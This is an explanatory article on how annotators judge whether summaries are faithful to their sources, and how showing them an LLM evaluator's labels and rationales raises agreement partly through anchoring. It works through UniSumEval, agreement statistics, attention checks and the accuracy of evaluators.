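# Using LLM evaluators' labels and rationales to help people judge summary faithfulness, and the risk of anchoring

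## What makes a summary faithful, and why do annotators disagree about it?

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now summarize news stories, meetings, medical papers and government reports, and some of what they write has no support in the original. A summary is *faithful* when its source text supports everything in it. To find out how often a model's summaries are faithful, researchers ask people to compare them with their sources, usually one sentence at a time. These judgments become *reference labels*, the answers that count as correct when researchers score summarizers or the automatic tools that check them.

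Checking summaries for faithfulness is slow, and annotators often disagree. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a test set of dialogue summaries, reports that professional linguists needed 36 minutes on average for one task, which covered five summaries of the same conversation. The linguists also disagreed a good deal. Some projects therefore use an *LLM evaluator*, a language model instructed to judge whether the source supports each summary sentence. Its verdict on a sentence is the *machine label* (such as "no error" or "entity error"), and its written reason is the *rationale*. In *assisted annotation*, people see this output before they give a final answer. In *unassisted annotation*, they work from the source and the summary alone. Judging whether the help is worthwhile depends on how good the unassisted labels are, and these are less reliable than their use as a standard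 suggests.

### Faithful, true and complete

Definitions of faithfulness allow some inference. Tang and colleagues accept a sentence if the document states or implies it. The definition in *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, also includes what the source "heavily implied". Two careful readers can disagree about whether something is implied heavily enough to count.

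Faithfulness is different from factual truth. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful. By the same logic, a summary that repeats a falsehood from its source is faithful.

Researchers disagree about whether to count it as an error when a model adds something true that isn't in the source. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied responses that models wrote from supplied documents. They count a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards as a hallucination, meaning unsupported content, if the documents never mention cards. Their reason is that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date. They also tag these passages so that users of the data can apply a softer rule. Tang and colleagues accept additions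 that are everyday common sense, and Bao and colleagues give acceptable additions a separate label, "benign". Annotators could therefore mark the same sentence as an error in one dataset and acceptable in another without anyone having misread it.

Completeness is also distinct from faithfulness. A summary that copied one minor sentence from a report would be perfectly faithful but nearly useless. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) scores faithfulness as the share of summary sentences without a factual error, and completeness as the share of the source's key facts that the summary includes. When Anthropic's model Claude 2.1 summarized long texts other than dialogues, it scored 99.3% on faithfulness and 32.0% on completeness.

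### Four kinds of error

Lee and colleagues sort unfaithful sentences into four types and illustrate them with one short text about the Jefferson Library. According to the text, the library dates from 1910, stands inside a city park and holds rare books, manuscripts and artifacts.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example on the library text |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-article | The sentence adds a fact, opinion or bias that the source cannot confirm | The library was the first to lend books online |
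| Entity | A name, number or main subject is wrong | The Jefferson School holds the rare books |
| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective changes how things relate | The library stands beside the park |
| Sentence | The whole sentence contradicts the source | The library is a modern structure |

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min et al., 2025) uses the same scheme in its MSumBench benchmark. The boundaries between error types are not sharp. "Modern" is a wrong adjective, so an annotator could reasonably label the last example a relation error. Real errors are also much subtler than these examples, and can occur in sentences where every name and number is right. In one TofuEval summary, a judge "has allowed" thousands of students to graduate, but in the source the ruling only *could* allow it. Another summary presents a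 speaker's opinion that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves as a fact.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Raw agreement, the share of sentences on which annotators give the same label, is a poor guide when most sentences are fine. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It sets the disagreement that annotators actually show, D_o, against the disagreement that chance would produce from the same mix of labels, D_e:

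α = 1 − D_o / D_e

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators judge 100 sentences and each flags 10 as errors. They flag 4 sentences in common, each flags 6 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 84. They agree on 88 sentences, so raw agreement is 88% and D_o is 0.12. Their 200 pooled labels contain 20 flags and 180 passes. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from these differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.181, or about 0.34.

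The gap between 88% agreement and an alpha of 0.34 comes from the many sentences that neither annotator flagged. Two people who each flagged ten sentences at random would agree on about 82 of the 100. If each annotator had flagged 50 sentences and they had still disagreed on 12, alpha would be about 0.76. Some studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement slightly differently and is 0.33 in the worked example, or Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two annotators.

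Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Where a trusted answer exists, *balanced accuracy* measures correctness by averaging the share of real errors caught and the share of correct sentences passed. Averaging the two shares matters when errors are rare. In TofuEval, only 4.4% of the sentences that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about the main topics of council meetings contained an error. An annotator who passed all of them unread would be right 95.6% of the time but would catch no errors, so their balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If the first annotator in the worked example was right every time, the second caught 4 of the 10 errors and passed 84 of the 90 correct sentences, which gives an ordinary accuracy of 88% and a balanced accuracy of 67%.

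### How well people agree without a machine's verdict

The linguists who annotated TofuEval had a practice session, several pilot rounds and individual feedback. Even so, on the summaries that two of them judged, Cohen's kappa was only 0.42 for broadcast interviews and 0.34 for council meetings, roughly the level of the worked example. Their written explanations showed that most of the trouble came from confusing faithfulness with completeness or relevance. Annotators had marked sentences as unfaithful because the summary left something out or because a sentence strayed from the requested topic. Tang and colleagues then reread the explanations and removed the false alarms, so the published labels are better than the kappas suggest. But reviewing only flagged sentences cannot catch errors that no annotator noticed.

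Annotators appear to agree far more in RAGTruth than in TofuEval. Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response independently and agreed on 91.8% of responses, and on 78.8% of the exact spans of text at fault. Neither figure is corrected for chance, but 43% of responses contain at least one error. If each annotator flagged about that share, they would agree on 51% of responses by chance, and 91.8% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8. The comparison with TofuEval is limited because only about a third of RAGTruth's source items call for summaries, while the rest call for answers to questions or descriptions of businesses. Agreement on whole responses is also easier to reach than agreement on spans, since two people can agree that a response contains an error while pointing at different words.

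Bao and colleagues went looking for hard cases. For FaithBench they chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and gave them to 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations. The annotation tool highlighted source sentences with a similar meaning but offered no verdict. Annotators could mark a passage as "benign", as "questionable" (people would differ about it) or as "unwanted" (a clear and harmful hallucination). Alpha depends heavily on what one does with the middle labels:

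- 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes alone;
- 0.679 when benign cases count as consistent and the contrast is with unwanted ones;
- 0.58 when questionable cases form a third class.

All three values measure agreement after annotators had discussed their differences and tried to resolve them. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0. Most of the passages were under 400 words, so length doesn't explain the low agreement.

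Annotators disagreed partly because it was unsettled whether a summary could rely on outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket, and a summary that says he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will see this as a paraphrase, while others will think the summary made it up. Ding and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label for sentences that the source supports only with the help of outside knowledge. Of 2,044 sentences, 9% received that label and 15% were plainly unfaithful. Under 1% were ambiguously worded, such as one about a factory moving "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the date could refer to the protests or the move.

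For GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the proportions were reversed, with 6% of sentences unfaithful and 16% in the two grey categories. With a summarizer like that, a yes-or-no label depends more on the project's rule about outside knowledge than on how carefully anyone reads.

Annotators can also agree closely and still miss unfaithful summaries. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) hired three freelancers through Upwork to check 96 summaries of short stories, sentence by sentence. Fleiss's kappa was 0.85, which most projects would take as proof of sound labels. Three of the researchers then judged the same summaries. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had passed, but missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. Before discussing their labels, the three researchers had agreed on only 46% of them.

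Subbiah and colleagues merged both sets of errors with a third, which other freelancers had found using suggestions from GPT-4 and the researchers had filtered by hand. The merged list held 60 unfaithful summaries. The original freelancers had identified 35 of them, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. That figure is inflated, because everything they flagged counts as a real error in the merged list. Most of the errors they missed were small. In one summary, a man turns a woman down and insults her, but in the story his husband insults her.

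The choice of annotators mattered as much as the instructions. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk called 97% of the story summaries faithful, while Upwork freelancers called 64% faithful and the researchers 45%.

### Why long sources are harder

An annotator can pass a claim after finding one passage that supports it, but to fail it must be confident that no such passage exists anywhere in the source, which gets harder as the source gets longer. Krishna and colleagues heard this from annotators who had judged summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, with sources of several thousand words. Almost all of them thought it necessary to read the whole document first, and most also ran keyword searches, which worked for names but poorly for emotions and words with many synonyms. In a test with planted errors, automatically highlighting likely passages made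 little difference to accuracy, which was 92% with highlights and 93% without.

The evidence for a single summary sentence may also be spread across several parts of the source. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) matched summary sentences to source sentences by shared words. They found that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences do not fit within a window of five sentences. Machine help does not remove the difficulty. Annotators in UniSumEval had such help, but they still agreed less on four of its five kinds of long text than on any kind of short text.

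Faithfulness is easier to judge in smaller units. When Krishna and colleagues had annotators rate individual clauses and averaged the results, instead of rating the whole summary at once, the spread between annotators on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers. This is a good argument against whole-summary labels, which are the only labels in many benchmarks.

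### Averaging bias

Annotators who label a whole summary are supposed to mark it unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) tested whether the labels in four benchmarks follow this rule or whether annotators pass a summary when most of it is right.

The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues used five small, freely available LLMs to judge each sentence as faithful (1) or not (0). They then combined the sentence scores by taking either the minimum, which implements the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence gets a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators are strict, their labels should correlate more closely with the minimum.

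They often did not. On HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the mean correlated better with the benchmark's labels for all five LLM judges, by up to 0.12. On AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, and DiverSumm, which mostly covers longer documents, the mean correlated better for three of the five judges, and the gaps were small.

Errors by the LLM judges could also explain this result, and Zhang and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Such errors affect the minimum more than the mean. A judge that errs on one sentence in ten will wrongly flag something in 27% of flawless three-sentence summaries, and each false flag reduces the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean much less. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much judge error the comparison can tolerate, then measured the actual error by labelling 492 sentences themselves. It ranged from 10% to 29%, depending on the judge and the benchmark.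 Every estimate is below its limit, but several of the uncertainty intervals extend above it. On AggreFact-CNN, for example, the limit is 17.5%, and the interval for the largest judge runs from 4% to 22%.

The two benchmarks with the clearest result are not well suited to studying human annotators' habits. HaluEval pairs 10,000 reference summaries, all counted as faithful, with 10,000 hallucinated counterparts. Its labels record where a text came from, so they need not reflect anyone's overall impression of it. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions and similar material, which the sentence-splitting software broke up so badly that the reviewer had to set aside 54% of the sampled units. That leaves the news and long-document summaries, where the correlations favour averaging only slightly. Zhang and colleagues show by simulation that a small gap can hide a large bias, but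 this isn't evidence that it does so here.

Their manual review is more persuasive. They took summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged a sentence, and checked the flagged sentences against the source. The reviewer confirmed an error in 10 of 13 sentences from AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 from AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 from DiverSumm and 24 of 27 from HaluEval. The review page hid the judges' predictions to avoid anchoring. But the reviewer had to label only the sentences that all five judges had flagged, so anyone who knew the procedure would also know what the judges had predicted.

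The suspicious summaries made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 7% of those in DiverSumm. These shares exclude errors that at least one of the five small judges missed.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on single sentences that human annotators had passed in TofuEval and MSumBench, splitting each sentence into separate claims. The five LLM judges unanimously rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences and 9.8% of the MSumBench ones. Annotators had plainly missed some errors, such as a wrong resolution number and a vote described as unanimous when the source recorded only that the ayes had it. But when a reviewer checked ten cases from each benchmark, only four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench were confirmed as errors, so the judges' unanimous rejections were wrong in 11 of the 20 cases. A rejection by LLM judges is a reason to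 recheck a human label, but the person who rechecks it has the same limits as the first annotator.

Unassisted labels are therefore an imperfect standard for judging assisted ones. When an annotator changes an answer after seeing a machine label, the change alone does not show whether they corrected an oversight or adopted a new mistake. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first-seen answer on a person's judgement, whether or not that answer is right. *Over-reliance* is accepting a machine label that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. Researchers can observe anchoring by comparing people who saw the machine's answer with people who did not, but to count over-reliance or under-reliance they also need to know which label was correct. Any errors in the reference labels carry over into those counts.

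## How is judging a summary turned into checking a machine's label?

For each summary sentence in UniSumEval, annotators first read Claude 2.1's label and rationale, then agreed or disagreed with the label. This changed the question from "is there an error here?" to "is this label right?", which a person can answer with far less reading.

### Where the machine labels came from

Lee and colleagues first used Claude 2.1 to choose source texts. They took 200 texts from each of nine datasets, had nine language models summarize them, and looked for texts that had led at least one model into an error. Claude 2.1 checked the summaries sentence by sentence. Its prompt defines the four error types described above plus a fifth category, "no error". It then asks the model to compare each sentence with the article, write one sentence explaining which error it has, and name the category. The model therefore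 writes its reason before it commits to a label. (The wording of the second step presumes that there is an error, which is odd when most sentences have none.)

Lee and colleagues kept 25 of the error-prone texts from each dataset, 225 in all. Each text had nine summaries, which made 2,025 summaries and 8,133 sentences. The selection worked well, as human annotators later found a real error in at least one summary for 93.3% of these texts.

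Annotators were then shown the stored labels and reasons to help them judge the summaries. The published counts of human judgments imply that Claude 2.1 had flagged 687 of the 8,133 sentences, or 8.4%, so the label was usually "no error". Claude 2.1 was also one of the nine summarizers, so annotators saw its evaluations of 225 summaries that it had written.

### Who checked them

Three people judged each sentence independently, for a total of 24,399 judgments. Lee and colleagues recruited them on Mechanical Turk from five English-speaking countries. Candidates needed an approval rating above 95%, at least 1,000 accepted tasks, and a perfect score on a ten-question comprehension test modelled on the real work. Those who passed earned 50% more than the average American minimum wage, plus $25 for every 500 consecutive high-quality judgments. The annotation cost over $30,000, or about $15 per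 summary, including two other tasks concerning the key facts in each source.

The annotators were non-experts and worked on sources of up to 10,462 words. Lee and colleagues introduced the machine's help mainly because they expected agreement on long texts to fall sharply without it.

### One sentence through the interface

Suppose the description of the Jefferson Library in the earlier example were a small part of a long report, and a person had to check the summary sentence "The library stands beside the park". The interface first highlights the 30% of source sentences that most resemble the summary sentence, as measured by BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Lee and colleagues set this threshold high so that the highlights would rarely omit the relevant passage. But the government reports in UniSumEval average 6,264 words, and the highlights change with every summary sentence,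 so the person may still have to search roughly 1,900 highlighted words each time.

Claude 2.1 might return the label "relation error" with the rationale that the article places the library inside a park, not beside it. With this rationale, the worker only has to find the phrase "nestled inside a park" and confirm that it contradicts the summary. They agree with the label and choose "relation error" on a multiple-choice form.

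Suppose instead that Claude 2.1 returns "no error", with the rationale that the article confirms the library's location by a park. The highlights are the same, because they depend on similarity, and a source sentence that contradicts a claim can resemble it as closely as one that supports it. The worker has the evidence on the screen but must notice the difference between "inside" and "beside" just after reading that there is no error, and agreeing with the wrong label takes no more effort than agreeing with the right one.

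Other sentences are even harder for the worker to check because the article has no passage about them. If the summary had included the claim that the library was the first to lend books online, Claude 2.1 could correctly identify it as missing from the article, but the worker would have to read the whole article to verify that.

### Attention checks

Workers paid by the task can earn more by clicking "agree" every time. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues replaced 20% of the tasks with checks with known answers. Each check showed a randomly chosen summary sentence that the source did not support, along with a machine label that they had set by hand to either "factually correct" or "factually incorrect". Workers should disagree with "factually correct" and agree with "factually incorrect". Lee and colleagues rejected any submission that failed a check and banned workers who failed repeatedly.

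Some safeguard of this kind is necessary. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project in which 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short texts written from longer descriptions. All of them had approval ratings above 90%, but only 24% passed the attention checks.

The UniSumEval checks catch workers who always agree with the machine's label, because they will eventually endorse a planted sentence labelled correct. The checks also catch workers who always disagree. But every planted sentence is wrong, so a worker who calls every sentence an error passes every check. This is plausible, since marking too many errors was a common fault among the workers in *Real-World Summarization*. The checks also can't show whether a worker accepts false alarms, because no planted sentence is a correct one labelled as an error.

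The more important gap is that the researchers used random sentences, which usually have nothing to do with the source. Someone reading about the Jefferson Library will reject a sentence about a hotel booking at a glance, whatever the label says, but might still accept "beside the park" when the machine labels it faithful. Passing the checks is therefore good evidence that a worker looked at the sentence, but weak evidence that they would overrule a plausible mistake.

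### Other ways to show machine help

A label with a rationale is only one option. The alternatives differ mostly in how much of the judgment they leave to the annotator.

| Form of help | What the annotator sees | What the annotator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | Source sentences that resemble the summary sentence | Find the evidence, look beyond the highlights if necessary, and reach a verdict |
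| Label only | "No error" or an error type | Find the evidence and work out why the label could be right or wrong |
| Label with rationale | The label and a written reason | Check the reason against the source, and look for errors that it leaves out |
| Pre-marked errors | A summary with suspect passages already marked | Confirm, correct or delete each mark, and read the unmarked text for missed errors |
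| Arguments on both sides | A case that the sentence is faithful and a case that it is not | Check the evidence for each case and decide between them |
| Disclosure after a first judgment | Nothing until they have answered, then the machine's label | Do the whole task alone, then reconsider any disagreement |

Projects often combine these. UniSumEval adds highlights to a label and a rationale. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* pairs its two-sided arguments with a tentative label from an adjudicator. The same model writes the arguments and acts as the adjudicator.

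Highlights are the most cautious choice, since they contain no verdict to copy. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) highlighted the 25% of source sentences most similar to each claim and showed no machine labels by default. Annotators who found a case difficult could request judgments from language models, but they had to consult at least three and then decide for themselves. This is close to disclosing labels after a first judgment, but unless annotators record an answer before consulting the models, researchers can't tell whether the models changed it.

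Showing annotators the label saves time, at least on simpler tasks. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotion labelling, two annotators reviewed a language model's labels for 40 short texts. When the researchers hid the labels, the work took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly. They went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts. The time saving may not carry over to judging faithfulness, where annotators spend much of their time searching a source document. A bare label shortens that search only if the annotator simply trusts it.

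Pre-marked errors carry a particular risk, because an annotator can deal with every mark and feel finished without looking for errors the model missed. In a related task, a language model proposed topic tags for the 257 research papers reviewed in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026). The researchers checked each tag against the paper and also looked for topics the model had missed. Without that second step, human review can remove a model's false alarms but cannot recover what it missed. The software workflow they followed keeps both the model's original tags and the human corrections, so a later reader can count the changes.

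Showing people the label after they make a first judgment saves the least work, and possibly none, but it records what each person thought before and after seeing the label.

### How often would a label shown today be wrong?

This would matter little if the labels were nearly always right. In UniSumEval, people overrode 19% of Claude 2.1's error flags and under 3% of its passes, but they had seen the labels first, so their corrections can't establish how accurate the labels were. Independent benchmarks are a better guide, and they cover much newer models.

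The broadest benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven human-labelled datasets, including TofuEval and RAGTruth, and averages balanced accuracy across them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, scored the same. The top five published systems are *decision models*, which only choose among preset answers, so they can supply a label but not a rationale.

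The six leading systems scored 80% to 84% on summaries of TofuEval's council meetings, 72% to 75% on its interviews and only 64% to 68% on news summaries from AggreFact-CNN. Missed errors seem to account for the poor result on news. One commercial decision model that Hobbs and Hinson ran themselves passed 97% of the faithful news summaries but caught 21 of the 57 unfaithful ones. Their own system, which breaks a summary into parts, caught 33. Summaries in that dataset are several sentences long, often with a single wrong detail. With only 57 cases the numbers are rough, but they support UniSumEval's choice to give each sentence its own label.

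General-purpose models are not obviously better. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same benchmark. The model was right on 78.4% of them, and its balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 73.8%. It approved 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, and the paper's counts imply that it rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones. Its "unsupported" labels were therefore wrong about a third of the time, and its "supported" labels about a ninth of the time. The researchers, who work for a chatbot company, asked for a label with no explanation. More hidden reasoning raised the model's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, but they did not test a prompt like Lee and colleagues', in which the model writes its reason first.

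Some of these apparent mistakes are due to flaws in the benchmark. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark, HoVer, in which 9.1% of the examples were judged ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. The paper therefore tests models on a cleaned version. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 on it and the older GPT-4o scored 76.1, using macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that, like balanced accuracy, gives both classes equal weight. The two measures differ, so the gap between 86.1 and 79.5 doesn't show the size of the effect of cleaning, but it does suggest that the uncleaned scores understate how good current evaluators are.

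The sentence-level error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for five LLM judges come closest to an annotator's situation. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger commercial models, which may well do better.

The choice of model can also change the labels substantially. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models judged the same 1,000 Bangla summaries. GPT-5.2 flagged none of them as containing a hallucination, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 25.5%. On a sample of 100 disagreements, human annotators who judged blind agreed with Claude in 84% of cases. Annotators shown GPT-5.2's labels would have seen all 1,000 summaries marked as free of hallucinations.

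Two evaluators with the same score can tend toward opposite mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's Decider both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, while Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

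The difference grows when errors are rare. Suppose each model labels 1,000 summary sentences, of which 60 are unfaithful, about the rate Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues measured error rates on whole responses, not sentences, so the numbers below only illustrate what the same rates would mean for sentences.

| Labels on 1,000 sentences | GPT-6 Sol | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful sentences flagged | 56 | 41 |
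| Unfaithful sentences passed | 4 | 19 |
| Faithful sentences flagged | 271 | 30 |
| Wrong labels in total | 275 | 49 |

With GPT-6 Sol, more than a quarter of the labels would be wrong, and five in six error flags would be false alarms. An annotator who accepted every flag would make the summaries look far less faithful than they are. With Decider, under 5% of the labels would be wrong, but an annotator who accepted every label would miss almost a third of the real errors. Attention checks like those in UniSumEval would not detect an annotator who reads each sentence but trusts every error flag, because an error flag on a planted sentence is always right.

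## Why does agreement rise when annotators see the same label?

Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the UniSumEval interface. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 when annotators saw only the highlighted source sentences, 0.55 when they also saw Claude 2.1's label, and 0.63 when they saw both the label and the rationale. With this help, non-experts went from agreeing with each other less than TofuEval's professional linguists did to agreeing much more. On council meetings, UniSumEval reached 0.65, while Lee and colleagues reported 0.40 for the linguists.

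The size of the gain is uncertain. Lee and colleagues do not report a margin of error, how many sentences or annotators the comparison involved, or which kinds of text it covered. Agreement across the whole benchmark averaged 0.60 with the full help, so the 0.63 presumably comes from a smaller sample.

Sample size matters because errors are rare. In the earlier example, two annotators each flagged 10 of 100 sentences and had 4 flags in common, for an alpha of 0.34. With 6 flags in common, alpha would be 0.56, and with 7 it would be 0.67. On 100 sentences, a single sentence could therefore account for the difference between 0.55 and 0.63, and two or three could account for the rise from 0.28 to 0.55. The larger rise is believable mainly because researchers have found the same effect in other annotation tasks.

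### Better reading or a shared influence

The label may help annotators catch errors they would otherwise miss. Suppose a summary of a 6,000-word report gets one date wrong. Without the label, one annotator might notice the error and another might not. If both see an error flag and a rationale that explains what to look for, they look again and find the wrong date, so they now agree because both are right.

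Annotators may also agree because they each accept the label without much checking, in which case they agree even when the label is wrong. Alpha is meant for people who judge independently, and annotators who see the same label don't, even if they never speak to each other.

Agreement can also rise without anyone rereading the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured language models' agreement with individual human annotators and then with the annotators' majority vote. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average with the majority vote, although the texts and the models' labels were the same. The paper notes that higher agreement need not mean more accurate labels, because a vote can overrule a defensible minority reading.

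In UniSumEval, the label alone produced 0.27 of the total 0.35 gain in agreement, although it contains no evidence from the source. This suggests that annotators agreed more because the same label influenced them all. But the result isn't conclusive, since a label can also improve annotators' reading by showing them which sentences to check again.

### How much copying would be enough?

A simple model shows how much copying alone could raise agreement. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often these annotators copied.

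Suppose each annotator copies the machine's label with probability c and otherwise judges the sentence alone. Suppose also that people flag as many sentences as the machine does, and that a person judging alone agrees with the machine as well as with another person, at an alpha of 0.28. Two annotators both copy with probability c², and then they always agree. In every other case at least one of them is judging alone, and the alpha between them is 0.28. Overall:

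α = c² + (1 − c²) × 0.28

Alpha is 0.55 if annotators copy the label 61% of the time and 0.63 if they copy it 70% of the time. If Claude 2.1 was about as accurate as a person judging alone, this copying would leave accuracy unchanged.

The same three alphas also fit a model in which nobody copies. Suppose annotators make unrelated mistakes and flag as many sentences as really contain errors. Then alpha depends only on their balanced accuracy, b:

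α = (2b − 1)²

| Help shown | Alpha | Share of labels copied, if accuracy stays the same | Balanced accuracy, if nobody copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 0.28 | 0% | 76% |
| Highlights and label | 0.55 | 61% | 87% |
| Highlights, label and rationale | 0.63 | 70% | 90% |

The same rise in alpha could therefore mean that annotators became much more accurate, that they did not improve at all, or that they read better but also copied. Telling these explanations apart requires checking the labels against the sources. When experts later did this for *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, the balanced accuracy of UniSumEval's labels was only 80%.

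### What the overrides show

Lee and colleagues say that their annotators did not accept machine labels indiscriminately, citing the *override rate*, the share of machine labels that annotators changed. Annotators rejected 398 of 2,061 error flags (19.31%) and 578 of 22,338 "no error" labels (2.59%), for a total of 976 of 24,399 labels (4%). These are individual judgments, so a rejection by one annotator does not mean that the other two rejected the same label.

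The claim is literally true, since people who accepted every label would have changed none, and the attention checks should have removed anyone who did that. But an override rate means little unless we know how often the labels were wrong. The annotators could have caught every missed error if 2.6% of the "no error" labels were wrong, but at most about a quarter of them if 10% were.

Heavy copying can also produce override rates like these. Suppose an annotator judges independently, flags 8.4% of sentences as Claude 2.1 did, and has a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28 with it. This annotator would reject 66% of Claude 2.1's error flags and 6% of its "no error" labels. If the annotator instead copied its labels 70% of the time and judged independently the rest, those rates would fall to 20% and 1.8%, close to the observed 19.3% and 2.6%.

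Lee and colleagues also break down the overrides by the type of model that wrote the summary. The table compares their counts with what the copying model predicts if annotators copy 70% of the time.

| Summaries written by | Error flags rejected | Copying model | "No error" labels rejected | Copying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, smaller models | 168 of 942 (17.8%) | 17.1% | 62 of 3,459 (1.8%) | 4.7% |
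| Open-source LLMs | 174 of 870 (20.0%) | 20.2% | 287 of 10,803 (2.7%) | 1.6% |
| Proprietary LLMs | 56 of 249 (22.5%) | 21.2% | 229 of 8,076 (2.8%) | 0.7% |
| All models | 398 of 2,061 (19.3%) | 20.0% | 578 of 22,338 (2.6%) | 1.8% |

Annotators rejected a larger share of error flags on summaries by stronger models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to subtler errors, which would be harder for an automatic evaluator to judge. They may be right, but the copying model predicts almost the same increase even if the errors are equally subtle. Claude 2.1 flagged 21% of sentences by the older models and only 3% of those by proprietary LLMs. When flags are that rare, a person judging alone is less likely to have flagged the same sentence by chance.

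The model fits the "no error" labels poorly. It predicts that overrides should become much rarer as the summarizers improve, but they became slightly more common. In summaries from proprietary LLMs, 229 of the annotators' 422 error judgments were on sentences that Claude 2.1 had passed, so people were clearly finding things to object to on their own. Some of these objections were probably real errors that Claude 2.1 had missed, and others may have been false alarms from strict or careless annotators, but the counts cannot separate the two.

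### Agreement with the machine and with each other

Annotators agreed more closely with Claude 2.1 than with each other. Based on the override counts, their judgments matched its labels 96% of the time, which works out to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75. Their agreement with each other averaged an alpha of 0.60.

The copying model predicts that annotators will agree more with the machine than with each other. If they copy its label two thirds of the time, they agree with each other at about 0.60 and with the machine at about 0.76, because one person copying is enough to match the machine.

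These two figures are much harder to explain if no annotator copied Claude 2.1's labels. People whose mistakes are unrelated can agree more with a machine than with each other only if the machine is more accurate than they are. Claude 2.1 would have needed a balanced accuracy of about 98% to produce these figures. Much newer systems averaged no more than 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, and that benchmark's flaws and different texts are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

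This comparison is better evidence of a shared influence than the rise in alpha is. It is still rough, because the 0.60 is an average over nine kinds of text and the 0.75 is calculated from all the judgments pooled together.

Annotators also seem not to have copied at the same high rate for every kind of text. If they had copied 70% of the time, alpha would have been at least 0.49, even if they agreed only by chance when judging alone. But alpha was 0.42 for medical papers, 0.43 for interviews and 0.48 for science fiction. Under the model's assumptions, annotators can't have copied more than about 65% of the labels on medical papers.

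Agreement also depended on how difficult the texts were. Lee and colleagues had annotators do a simpler task, matching key facts to summary sentences, without showing them a machine verdict. The kinds of text with the least agreement on this task were mostly those with the least agreement about faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine kinds. If annotators had simply been approving labels, the difficulty of the source should have mattered less.

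### Earlier evidence from grammatical annotation

Long before LLMs existed, linguists built collections of grammatically labelled text by running an automatic tool and having people correct its mistakes. An influential early example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text described by Marcus and colleagues in 1993. Annotators who labelled each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from scratch agreed on 92.8% of words. When they corrected the output of a tagger, a program that assigns these labels, they agreed on 96.5%. Working from scratch also took twice as long and led to about 50% more errors, so correcting the tagger looked better on all three measures.

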